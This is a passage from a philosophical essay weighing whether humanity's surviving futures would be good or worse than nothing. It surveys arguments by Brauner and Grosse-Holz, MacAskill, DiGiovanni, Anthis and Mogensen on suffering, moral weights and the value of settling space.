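Combining the three groups requires deciding how much a beetle's experience counts relative to a person's. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model gives a positive total if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative total if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. The sign changes because the square root gives insects more weight relative to people. A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and a small insect's has about 100,000, so a person counts a million times as much as the insect under the first rule but only a thousand times as much under the second.

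Suppose there are 100,000 insects per person in the future, and that an insect's life is as bad, relative to its moral weight, as a human life is good. If we weight lives by neuron count, the insects together count as a tenth of a person, and the total welfare per person is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If we weight them by the square root of neuron count, the insects count as a hundred people, and the total is 1 − 100 = −99.

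These simplified figures are not the model's own inputs, but they show another assumption. At today's ratio of 100 million or more to one, the total in this example is −99 or worse even with weights based on neuron count, so the positive result also requires settlers to take far fewer insects with them than Earth has now. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the ratio to fall, but they list this among several assumptions in which they have little confidence, along with how much insects matter and whether humanity will ever improve wild animals' lives. They say that changing these assumptions could flip the sign again. Nobody knows how the intensity of experience depends on neuron count, so the model gives no good reason to believe either sign.

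The extrapolation also leaves out digital minds, which could outnumber all other minds. Someone who made the same extrapolation a few centuries ago would probably have ignored animals and would not have known that there were other galaxies to settle.

### What future agents will want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their main argument on what future agents are likely to want rather than on today's numbers. They expect a powerful civilization to get roughly what it aims at, and think it very unlikely to aim at things we would, on reflection, find bad. If future agents mostly want what we would want, or want things we don't care about either way, their deliberate efforts should do more good than harm.

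One premise is that future agents will be able to shape the world to their preferences. Technology has mostly helped people do this so far, but it is less obvious that anyone controls the overall direction. Markets and political systems produce many outcomes that hardly anybody would choose, and the writer Brian Tomasik has observed that humane values have only mild control even now. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that future agents will probably have better tools for settling disagreements. They add that if nobody is in control, the results should be unrelated to our values rather than opposed to them.

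Another premise is that future agents will care about more than themselves. Evolution might remove this concern, because an agent that helps others only when doing so benefits itself should outcompete one that helps for its own sake. Christiano replies that competition over very long periods selects for patience. An altruist who plans far ahead will gather and defend resources just as a selfish agent would, then use them to help others later. Tomasik accepts the logic but doubts that very patient altruists would have an advantage over corporations and governments with medium-term plans.

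The most important premise is that future agents' concern for others will rarely be the reverse of ours. If they reflect carefully, they will have more intelligence and time than we do, and perhaps machines that let them feel what another creature feels, which should bring them closer to the conclusions we would reach ourselves. If they don't reflect, or if a misaligned AI is in charge, their goals could be almost anything. Very few possible goals are the exact opposite of ours, and an AI that maximizes paperclips, for example, does not aim to make anyone miserable.

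Counting possible goals in this way is less convincing for agents like humans, who did not get their goals at random. Some human preferences, such as sadism and the desire for revenge, are aimed directly at other people's suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit this, but they think kind preferences are much more common and that societies amplify the difference. If 5 percent of people want to hurt some group and 95 percent object, the majority will usually pass laws against it, and fewer than 5 percent will do it. This seems right about cruelty for its own sake, at least where the majority holds power. It applies less to agents who threaten to cause suffering to extract concessions, since they need not enjoy cruelty.

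Indifference is a more serious problem for the argument than malice. Slave owners mostly wanted cheap labour, and people who buy factory-farmed meat want meat. Neither goal is the opposite of ours, but both have caused enormous suffering as a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that in several of the most discussed risks of astronomical suffering, the suffering would also be a side effect. A future civilization could create vast numbers of conscious programs to do its work or to serve as experimental subjects. These programs might far outnumber the agents in charge and have no say in how they live.

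If the agents in charge don't care about these minds, the minds' welfare depends on how they happen to be built. Evolution seems to have made animals' worst pains stronger than their greatest pleasures, because a single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating can do as much good. Animals also stop enjoying food when they have had enough, because one that never tired of eating would neglect everything else. Designed minds need not have either feature, but nobody has experience of designed minds that feel, so we can't say what their default welfare would be. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even slight concern for these minds would improve their welfare a lot, provided that their productivity doesn't depend on misery.

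Their other reply is that agents who care about welfare would do more than treat their tools well. They could build minds specifically to be happy, which should produce far more happiness per unit of energy than minds built for work. For comparison, the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and only a small part of that goes to conscious experience.

This reply requires deliberate effort to be much better at producing welfare than indifference is at producing harm. Suppose a civilization has 100 units of resources and uses one of them to build minds designed to be happy, which produces 100 units of value. It uses a fortieth as much to build minds designed to suffer, which subtracts 2.5. Nearly 99 units go to other purposes. If their side effects are neutral on average, the total is 97.5. If each of those units does harm worth 1, a hundredth of the good that a unit of deliberate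 benevolence does, the total falls slightly below zero. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the ratio of that good to that harm to be very large, possibly several orders of magnitude, but they have not measured it, and the minds in question do not exist yet.

They conclude that settling space has positive expected value on a majority, "but not overwhelming majority", of views about welfare, and negative value only on views that give suffering considerably more weight than happiness. They expect the better futures to be much further from zero value than most of the worse ones, because somebody in the better futures will be trying to create value, while the agents in most of the worse ones will be selfish or have goals that mean nothing to us. They don't claim that most futures will be good. Their argument is a reasonable one against expecting worlds that are deliberately made terrible, but it is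 much weaker evidence about worlds that are terrible through carelessness.

### Leaving the decision to wiser successors

Someone who is unsure whether settling space would be good might still want humanity to survive, so that better-informed people can decide. Extinction permanently rules out human settlement, whereas survivors can study the question and decide against settling if they conclude it wouldn't be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the benefit of keeping this choice "option value". They discuss it separately because it is easy to overlook, but a complete calculation of F would already include it, so adding it to F would count it twice.

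They think it is small, partly because successors would have to meet several conditions at once. The successors would need better values than ours or a better understanding of the consequences, and they would have to act on their conclusion even if there were fortunes to be made in space. They would also have to stop every group that wanted to leave, since a single one could start the expansion. Successors only slightly wiser than we are would probably fail to meet one of these conditions.

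The other difficulty is that successors good enough to refuse to settle space are the ones whose settlements would have done the least harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented numbers for the value of settling space. The moral view in each row is the one we would hold after reflection.

| Moral view | Indifferent successors | Good successors |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness | −100 | −10 |
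| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good successors who found the first view correct would stay at home, which turns the −10 into 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The −100 remains, because indifferent successors would go ahead anyway. In a separate model, where the value of the future had a 90 percent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, option value was only 0.07.

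Option value may be somewhat larger in the worlds we are considering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz include futures run by a misaligned AI among those in which Earth's civilization settles space, and many of their indifferent successors are AIs of this kind. If the AI has killed everyone, the formula already counts its future under extinction, as R. The remaining worlds are more likely to be run by people who can change their minds. But people can be indifferent too, and a company or government with a long lead in AI could decide the matter before anyone had studied it.

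### A narrow target

Even if F is positive, it could be anywhere from barely above zero to nearly as high as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that F would probably be near the bottom of that range without a deliberate effort to find and bring about the best outcomes. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, which they define as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They use gambles to define the values in between, so a future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call a future "mostly-great" if it is worth at least 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it is worth at least 0.9.

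Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a world they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live in it at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. On an "easygoing" moral view, this world and many others like it are at least mostly great. On a "fussy" view, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and common-sense utopia could have a tiny fraction of the best future's value.

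On a fussy view, a single mistake can lose most of the value a future could have had. For example, a civilization could choose the wrong theory of wellbeing. Hedonists hold that only the quality of experience makes a life go well, while objective-list theorists add other goods, such as knowledge and friendship. Today the two theories have mostly the same practical implications, because health and education help people on either one. But a civilization that can design minds has to choose between them. It could fill its planets with machines that feel constant bliss and do nothing else, or with people who love and discover things. If the machines produce a thousand times more happiness from the same resources and hedonism is true, the civilization that chooses people achieves a thousandth of the value it could have. If the objective-list theory is true, the machines may be worth almost nothing.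 Everyone in either civilization might be perfectly satisfied, so nobody would object to the mistake.

Splitting the resources evenly would secure about half of the achievable value whichever theory is true. That works well for one question, but Moorhouse and MacAskill list many others, including what rights to give digital minds and how large the population should be. If half the value is lost on each of five such questions, 1/32 of it remains, or about 3 percent.

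They make the same point with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their figures match a model with five factors. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, so an average future is about 6.5 percent as good.

This result depends heavily on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to get one question right would probably do better on the others. In the extreme case, where all five factors always take the same value, the average future is about 17 percent as good as the best. The model also multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so it can't produce a negative number and can't be evidence that F is positive.

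### Which moral views are easy to satisfy?

Whether common-sense utopia is nearly as good as possible depends on how value grows with resources. On the total view it grows roughly in proportion. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Spreading further would not be enough either, because the best uses of matter are probably many times better than typical good uses, just as the best experiences seem to be many times better than typical good ones.

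Many people would instead say that value levels off, so that beyond some point more galaxies of happy people add little. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views of this kind are fussy too. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilizations, then humanity's contribution is so small that value rises almost linearly with it, as on the total view.

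A ceiling on the difference humanity makes avoids that problem, but the result then depends on how the view combines good and bad. If each has its own ceiling, and one happy solar system gets halfway to the ceiling on good, then by symmetry one solar system's worth of misery gets halfway to the ceiling on bad. A civilization spread over billions of galaxies would then have to be almost entirely free of suffering to count as mostly great.

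The view is easygoing if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. But then a million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of misery would cancel out, leaving a future no better than extinction, and adding a single common-sense utopia would make that future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible, and most people probably would too.

They point out that their conclusion has a strange consequence. If common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.6, we should hope for a 60 percent chance of eutopia and a 40 percent chance of extinction rather than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. They don't say that anyone should take this gamble, since it may be wrong to risk other people's lives. Hardly anyone who pictured the two options would hope for the gamble, and that intuition is evidence for an easygoing view. One could reasonably trust it more than any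 of the formal theories, since they all have consequences that are hard to accept.

Dividing one's confidence between theories doesn't settle the matter. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a view without a ceiling and 0.8 on each of two views with a ceiling. The plain average is 0.53, which barely counts as mostly great. But that average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that fairer ways of comparing the views give more influence to the one without a ceiling, and so to the fussy answer. They also admit that the choice of method can change which option comes out best.

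### Would anyone aim at it?

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a companion essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, uses this comparison to argue that great futures could be rare among possible futures without being very unlikely. If most powerful people came to understand what makes a future good and wanted to bring it about, that rarity would hardly matter.

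The surviving worlds might be good partly because moral views can improve. Almost no society now defends slavery, though nearly every society once accepted it. Advanced AI might help people reason better about ethics, as it may help them do better physics. Careful inquirers could converge on moral truths if there are any. Even if there are none, people might still reach similar conclusions after enough thought because they share much of their biology.

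But Forethought's standard is demanding, because the convergence has to be widespread, accurate and able to motivate people. Agreement today is weak evidence that this will happen, because much of it concerns things that are useful on almost any theory, and the example of the blissful machines shows how that agreement could break down. People may also know what would be best but prefer to use their share of the galaxy for themselves.

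Compromise could make up for some of this. Many people care mostly about their own families and about Earth, and they would lose very little by leaving distant galaxies to others. If a minority wants to fill those galaxies with the best possible lives, a trade could give both sides more than 99 percent of what they want. This is probably the best reason to expect a high F without assuming that everyone becomes altruistic, but people must be able to make and enforce such bargains. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, caution that threats could cancel the gains or reverse them. If one group values happy minds, another can demand resources by threatening to create miserable ones. After working through these arguments, one of the two put the value of the future given survival at 5 to 10 percent of that of the best feasible future.

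### All or nothing

A very different picture is common among people who worry about AI. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* rejects this picture and describes it as a simplified story in which a single very powerful AI arrives fairly soon. If its makers have solved alignment, the result is close to utopia, and if they haven't, everyone dies. The probability distribution would then have one peak near 0 percent of the possible value and another near 100, with little in between. Soares's odds fit this picture, since he expected at least 95 percent of the potential value in nearly every case where superintelligence is aligned.

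Part of the disagreement with Moorhouse and MacAskill is about what "aligned" means. For Soares, an aligned superintelligence aims at what people would ideally want, so anyone who has built one has already solved the problem of convergence. If alignment means only that an AI reliably does what its owners ask, the outcome still depends on what they ask for, and they might ask for common-sense utopia. The all-or-nothing picture is therefore most plausible if developers can and will build the kind of AI Soares describes.

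The essay doubts that the surviving worlds will be good. It considers alignment more likely to be easy than the standard story does, but thinks it somewhat unlikely that humanity will attempt anything like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. It expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly, surpassing humans at mathematics before it can do everything. It also expects people to find trading with AI systems easier than others suppose. The future would then look more like the present, as a compromise among many parties, and its value could fall anywhere on the scale.

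These reasons come from a self-described quick list, which gives no numbers for them. They make a middling political outcome more likely, but whether that outcome has middling value depends on the moral view. Someone with an undemanding view might value a world of happy people and imperfect institutions at 0.7, while a strict total utilitarian might value it at 0.0001 because its people settled only a few stars. The same forecast can therefore give a range of values on one view and a single cluster near zero on another.

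### Size and sign

A future that achieves 1 percent of the best feasible value can still be enormously good, because the best feasible future is a civilization that makes ideal use of 20 billion galaxies. If common-sense utopia lasts for 10,000 years and people live for 100, it would contain 10 trillion wonderful lives, or 1,250 for every person alive today. If each death in an extinction is as bad as one of those lives is good, F is 1,250 times L, and the expected value of the future is positive at any extinction risk below 99.92 percent. A strict total utilitarian could accept all of this and still think that such a future would waste almost all of the value that was possible.

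The dispute over how close we will come to the best future is therefore about how large F is, and no position in it makes F negative. MacAskill says his subject is making good futures better rather than avoiding futures worse than nothing. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones. But in draft work he estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as goods.

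When F is smaller, a smaller error about the bad worlds is enough to make it negative. If one surviving world in a hundred is worth −1,000 and the other ninety-nine average 100, F is 89. If the other ninety-nine average only 5, F is about −5.

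## Reasons the surviving worlds could be worse than nothing

The value of survival, F, could be negative for an empirical reason or a moral one. Terrible worlds might be more common, or contain more suffering, than Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect. Or suffering might matter so much more than happiness that even a mostly happy future is worse than an empty universe. A person can accept either claim without the other.

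### Routes to vast suffering

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes futures with orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today, possibly spread across trillions of sentient beings. Such a future affects F only if humans or their descendants survive in it. If they don't, the formula counts it under extinction, as part of R.

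Much of the worry concerns digital minds, conscious programs that a civilization might create to do its work. According to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), there could be billions or trillions of them, and if people wrongly dismissed them as mere machines, their suffering could exceed all the suffering humans have ever inflicted. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) collected expert forecasts, which suggested a risk of catastrophe for digital minds in the near term. As the paper notes, the overall outcome for digital minds could still be positive despite such a catastrophe, so the risk doesn't show that F is negative.

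Anthony DiGiovanni, who published a long critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz in 2021, thinks past moral progress gives little reassurance about the future. Someone in 1921 might have predicted that such progress would keep humans from causing more suffering in the coming century than they already did. Factory farming would have proved that person badly wrong. Digital minds are even stranger to us than chickens are, so people may find it even harder to sympathize with them.

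Wild animals could also multiply without anyone planning it, if settlers took ecosystems to other planets or ran detailed simulations of nature. DiGiovanni supposes a one-in-a-million chance that a surviving humanity fills a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife. In expectation, that adds one Earth's worth of wild animals, as many as human extinction would leave on Earth. If their lives are bad on balance, human survival is worse for wild animals than extinction unless people also end all wild suffering on Earth. DiGiovanni presents these figures as conservative but doesn't derive them from anything, and the same calculation would apply to a million planets of contented animals.

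The threats that Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about could also lead to suffering created on purpose, because a power might carry out one threat so that others would believe the next. Both sides would do better by agreeing, but game theory gives several reasons why rational parties can fail to agree. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Jacy Reese Anthis (2022) lists threats among his reasons for pessimism, but he notes that parties can commit in advance to ignoring threats and that nobody has to carry out a threat that works.

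Cruel or indifferent rulers could make any of these outcomes permanent. Christiano's argument that competition favours patient altruists gives only limited reassurance, because a dictator who can extend his life or copy his mind into a computer has selfish reasons to be patient too.

### Anthis's list

Nobody has measured how likely any of these routes is. Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute, tried instead to list all the arguments about the value of "human expansion", meaning survival followed by the settlement of space. Most of his reasons for optimism have a close counterpart among his reasons for pessimism.

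| Subject | Reason for optimism | Reason for pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| History | Violence, disease and poverty have declined | Humans have a long record of harming one another and animals |
| Intentions | Technology gives people more control, and they mostly want good things | People also want power, status and revenge |
| Evolution | It can favour altruism and self-sacrifice | It tends to produce more suffering than happiness |
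| Power | Beings who can suffer may be able to protect themselves | They may be powerless |
| Dealings between groups | Cooperation benefits those who take part | Threats can make suffering useful |

The two sides often cite the same facts. Factory farming can be read as evidence that human intentions are mostly good, because the suffering is a side effect, or that they aren't, because people could end it and choose not to. Anthis includes both readings and warns against counting the same evidence twice.

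He also lists several possible asymmetries between good and bad. The worst experiences might be more intense than the best ones, or take less energy to produce. When people imagine intense pain and intense pleasure and weigh one against the other, the pain tends to seem larger. Some people also think we have strong reasons to avoid creating miserable people and little or no reason to create happy ones. Anthis rejects that last view and treats a unit of suffering as equal to a unit of happiness. His doubts about the future are therefore mostly empirical, and a total utilitarian could share them.

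Anthis scored each argument and combined the scores in several ways, using his own estimates and other people's. The total was highly negative about 30 percent of the time, weakly negative 40 percent, weakly positive 30 percent and almost never highly positive. His own scores sum to −7, or to −410 if each extra point doubles an argument's weight.

These percentages show how subjective scores for about two dozen overlapping arguments add up under different methods, not how likely the future is to be bad. Anthis tells readers to take all such estimates with "golf balls of salt". A reader who corrected what he saw as double-counting got a much more optimistic answer from the same table. Anthis replied that because the sign flips so easily, he concludes only that the expected value is "not highly positive". His essay supports that claim fairly well, but a future that is not highly positive can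 still be better than nothing.

### Is suffering easier to produce than value?

Many people who hope for a great future think value is complex and needs friendship and knowledge as well as bliss. But suffering alone seems enough to make a world very bad. DiGiovanni quotes a comparison by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, in which a world of intense, mindless pleasure may be better than nothing but is not very good, while a world of intense physical pain is vastly worse than nothing.

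If Hurka's comparison is right, futures that miss Moorhouse and MacAskill's narrow target may be worse than their model implies. The model can't assign a future a negative value, but if suffering is simple, a future can lack nearly everything that would make it good and still contain enough pain to make its value well below zero.

Suppose a good future is worth 100 and needs five things to go right, each with an independent 80 percent chance. All five go right about 33 percent of the time, so F is positive if the failures are worth more than about −49 on average. With ten such conditions, the chance of success falls to about 11 percent, and the failures must average more than about −12 for F to be positive. Complexity alone doesn't make F negative, but it means that less suffering would be enough to do so. DiGiovanni accepts that a few ideal futures could contain enough value to outweigh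 the rest. He also accepts that his argument is weaker for anyone who thinks plain pleasure cancels plain pain, because a future without the more complicated goods may still contain plenty of pleasure.

DiGiovanni is less confident than Brauner and Grosse-Holz that future agents will rarely want the opposite of what we would want on reflection. Cultures that favour spreading life tend to outlast those that don't, so future agents may approve of expansion even where it creates misery. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guessed that these agents would devote 40 times as many resources to altruism as to malice. DiGiovanni would allow at most 10 times as many, though neither figure is based on data. If their other guesses stay the same, his limit means humanity would relieve at most half as much existing harm as it deliberately creates, rather than up to twice as much.

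### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

In the moral part of the critique, DiGiovanni challenges the assumption that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. This objection doesn't depend on a pessimistic forecast.

Parfit pointed out that, on the total view, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described a worse version, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population also includes a great many people in agony. The invented worlds below show how this version arises.

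| World | Population | Welfare of each person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 100 | 100 million |
| B, people in agony | 10 million | −100 | −1,000 million |
| B, everyone else | 1.2 trillion | 0.001 | 1,200 million |

World B has a total of 200 million, so the total view ranks it above World A, where everyone is extremely happy and nobody suffers. Giving suffering more weight doesn't prevent this ranking. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the agony in World B comes to −10 billion, but increasing the number of barely good lives to 10.2 trillion brings the total back to 200 million.

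DiGiovanni thinks we should instead accept what he calls the Perfection Dominance Principle. Suppose nobody in a world experiences anything bad, and everyone experiences as much good as we care to imagine. Under the principle, this world is no worse than any world where a vast number of beings experience only extreme suffering, no matter who else lives there. The total view violates the principle when it implies that World B is better.

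The surviving worlds could be worse than nothing if no amount of happiness can outweigh sufficiently intense suffering. Philosophers call this view "lexical" because it ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, comparing extreme suffering first and considering happiness and milder pains only to break a tie. On this view, a future with ten trillion wonderful lives and one life of unbearable torment is worse than an empty universe.

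World B supports that verdict less strongly than it may seem to, because part of what makes it repugnant is that the lives meant to compensate for the agony are so dull. Someone could deny that trivial pleasures can outweigh agony but still think that trillions of wonderful lives can. DiGiovanni replies that a form of the problem remains, because the compensating lives could consist of intense joy and almost equally intense misery. He admits that readers who mainly object to the dullness may find this version less troubling.

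### A formal argument that some suffering is too bad to outweigh

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives the lexical view from two other premises.

Premise 1: Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.

Premise 2: Adding any group of lives, however good, together with enough lives not worth living makes the world worse.

He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that the ranking is consistent from one comparison to the next, and that people who are equally well off in both outcomes don't affect the ranking.

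If a hundred tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, then so is a single tortured life. If one tortured life were no worse than, say, a thousand slightly bad lives, then a hundred tortured lives would be no worse than a hundred thousand slightly bad ones, which contradicts the assumption.

By the second premise, adding any group of happy people along with enough slightly bad lives, say a billion, makes the world worse. One tortured life is worse than those billion lives, so adding the same happy people with one tortured life instead is worse still. No number of happy people can therefore compensate for the tortured life.

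Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept this conclusion. Someone who rejects the first premise will most naturally say that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of pure agony. Someone who rejects the second can say that some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a theory that fits this second response. The theory adds up welfare but gives priority to what is deep and important in a life over what is trivial, so a deep good can compensate for a deep harm. The second premise is probably easier to give up, because a slightly bad life is nearly neutral and most people have no firm intuitions about billions of them.

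### Objections and replies

Ord objects that people accept pain for the sake of pleasure all the time. *Toby Ord's Main Argument Against Negative Utilitarianism Is Correct* quotes the examples of going to the gym and sprinting for the bus to get to the theatre. Magnus Vinding of the Center for Reducing Suffering answers that exercise also prevents the suffering caused by poor fitness. Defenders of a lexical view don't really need this answer, because they can set the threshold for extreme suffering far above the discomfort of running for a bus.

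But pain comes in degrees, so with any threshold, a tiny difference in intensity would make an enormous moral difference. No amount of happiness could outweigh pain just above the threshold, while enough happiness could outweigh pain just below it. DiGiovanni replies that the step-by-step argument against thresholds has the same structure as an argument for fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a certain modest good. People who reject a step in that argument can't object to lexical views merely for having a threshold.

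Lexical views also have strange implications for risk. They seem to rank a mediocre world above one that is nearly perfect but has a minute chance of a single unbearable experience. DiGiovanni responds that the total view has a similar problem, since it can rank a world of pure agony with a minute chance of some stupendous joy above a world full of bliss. Both views have trouble with small probabilities, but that doesn't make the lexical ranking more plausible.

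Others suspect that we can't imagine huge amounts of happiness, and so fail to see that they could outweigh agony. DiGiovanni points to biases in the other direction. Evolution favours creatures that consider their lives worth living whatever those lives contain, and the happiness for which people accept pain often relieves or distracts from other suffering. He concedes that some biases favour his side too. For example, humans have so far experienced greater depths of suffering than heights of happiness, so we may underestimate the happiness that future technology could make possible.

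Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" is often taken to support the lexical view. The happiness of a splendid city depends on the misery of one child, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks readers sympathize with them because the city wrongs the child. He imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country and that the city doesn't depend on her suffering, although saving her would destroy it. In that case, he no longer feels that the city's happiness can't justify leaving her there.

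Some counterexamples apply only to theories that add up pains of every size. Gustafsson's *Against negative utilitarianism* (2022) describes a case in which such a theory ranks an outcome with torture above one with bliss and many pinpricks. Lexical views can avoid this result, as the Center for Reducing Suffering points out, because on these views torture is worse than any number of pinpricks. Gustafsson gives a separate counterexample to lexical views.

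### The break-even weight

Most people who give priority to suffering don't hold a lexical view. They give suffering some multiple of the weight of happiness, and we can calculate how large the multiple must be to make F negative. Suppose a surviving world is good with probability q and bad otherwise. When happiness and suffering count equally, a good world is worth G and a bad one −B. If suffering counts w times as much as happiness, and the good worlds contain none of it, then

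F = q × G − (1 − q) × w × B,

which is positive exactly when

w < (q × G) / ((1 − q) × B).

If 95 percent of surviving worlds are good, and each bad world contains as much suffering as a good one contains happiness, F is negative only if suffering counts more than 19 times as much as happiness (0.95/0.05 = 19). The table shows how likely good worlds must be for F to be positive at different weights on suffering.

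| Weight on suffering (w) | Good worlds ten times larger (G = 10B) | Equal size (G = B) | Bad worlds ten times larger (B = 10G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 4 | 29% | 80% | 98% |
| 10 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 19 | 66% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

If good and bad worlds are equally far from zero, MacAskill's draft estimate that bad has four to ten times the moral weight of good means that good worlds need a probability of 80 to 91 percent for the expected value to be positive. If Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right that the better futures are much further from zero than most of the worse ones, 29 to 50 percent could be enough. The relative distance of the best and worst worlds from zero can therefore matter as much as the moral weight, and nobody has good evidence about that distance.

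Realistic good worlds would also contain some suffering, which lowers the limit. Suppose each good world has 100 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, and each bad world has 100 units of suffering and no happiness. If 95 percent of worlds are good, F becomes negative once suffering counts about 14 times as much as happiness, compared with 19 times if good worlds contained no suffering.

This condition does not include the probability of extinction, p, so people who disagree about p still need to give suffering the same weight to conclude that F is negative.

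On a lexical view, no finite weight on extreme suffering is high enough, so any real chance of such suffering makes the future worse than an empty universe. Mogensen notes that one could avoid this conclusion by setting the threshold for extreme suffering so high that perhaps no life will ever reach it, or by saying that tortured lives are impossible to outweigh only when there are many of them. The second option helps very little if the future is big. He cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people, so even a threshold of ten billion tortured lives would be only one life in a billion billion.

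A person who is unsure how much weight suffering deserves should probably give it more weight than happiness. DiGiovanni quotes MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, who write that some plausible views do this and that no reasonable view gives suffering less weight. If someone thinks suffering deserves either 1 or 37 times the weight of happiness, with equal probability, and measures happiness the same way in both cases, the average weight on suffering is 19.

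### Why a negative verdict does not justify causing extinction

A negative F may seem to imply that someone should bring about human extinction. Critics have used this implication since the 1950s to reject negative utilitarianism, the theory that our only duty is to minimize suffering. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that traditional utilitarianism faces the same objection, because it implies that killing everyone in a paradise would be right if slightly happier beings replaced them. Knutsson concludes that the objection gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. The objection is still a reason to doubt any theory that permits whatever produces the best total.

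Mogensen's lexical view only ranks outcomes and doesn't determine what anyone should do. A person can hold it and still believe that killing is wrong, or that we have other reasons to preserve humanity.

DiGiovanni argues only that it is defensible not to work on preventing extinction, and he firmly rejects trying to cause it. Any such attempt would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, so it would be counterproductive even for someone who thought extinction good in principle. People with different values also have strong reasons to cooperate. An attempt could fall short and cause a global catastrophe instead, leaving survivors who are less humane and less able to work together. And since anyone's moral theory may be mistaken, both moral uncertainty and common sense weigh against so extreme and irreversible an act. (Richard Pettigrew's argument about hastening extinction starts from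 aversion to risk, and raises separate questions.)

Extinction might not reduce suffering, because others could settle space in our place. Even if human settlement would be bad, survival is better than extinction if the probability that others replace us, multiplied by how many times as bad as us they would be, is greater than one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the probability at 30 percent, so the others would have to be more than three and a third times as bad. A misaligned AI would almost certainly replace us, so it would only have to be slightly worse than we are. DiGiovanni very tentatively guesses that it would cause slightly less suffering than humans. Nobody can be confident which side of such a comparison is worse, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

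DiGiovanni and Anthis would rather make the surviving worlds better. DiGiovanni favours cooperation between AI developers and governments, and designing AI systems with safeguards that make s-risks less likely. Anthis recommends research on digital minds and on how AI systems could cooperate, along with efforts to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. People who disagree about whether F is positive can support this work. If G and B are both 100, moving one percentage point of probability from bad worlds to good ones raises F by 2 when suffering and happiness count equally, and by 20 when suffering counts 19 times as much.

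## Whether better odds or better outcomes would add more value

Someone who wants to raise the expected value of the future can try to make survival more likely, or try to make the worlds where humanity survives better. In 2025 MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell published a simple model for comparing these aims, which multiplies the chance of surviving this century, S, by the value of survival, F:

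EV = S × F.

This is the earlier formula, (1 − p) × F, except that S is the chance of avoiding every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction. F is now a fraction of the value of the best feasible future, as it was for Moorhouse and MacAskill. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill 2026) counts us as failing to survive if something happens by 2100 that makes it nearly certain the future's value will be within 0.001 of zero. MacAskill thinks this covers the standard scenarios of takeover by a misaligned AI.

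### The ratio

If we removed every risk to survival, S would rise to 1 and the expected value would rise from S × F to F, a gain of F × (1 − S). If we instead made every surviving future as good as the best feasible one, F would rise to 1 and the expected value would rise to S, a gain of S × (1 − F). The loss from poor quality is therefore larger than the loss from non-survival by a factor of

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S).

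The table applies this formula to MacAskill's cases and to some with a much higher risk.

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

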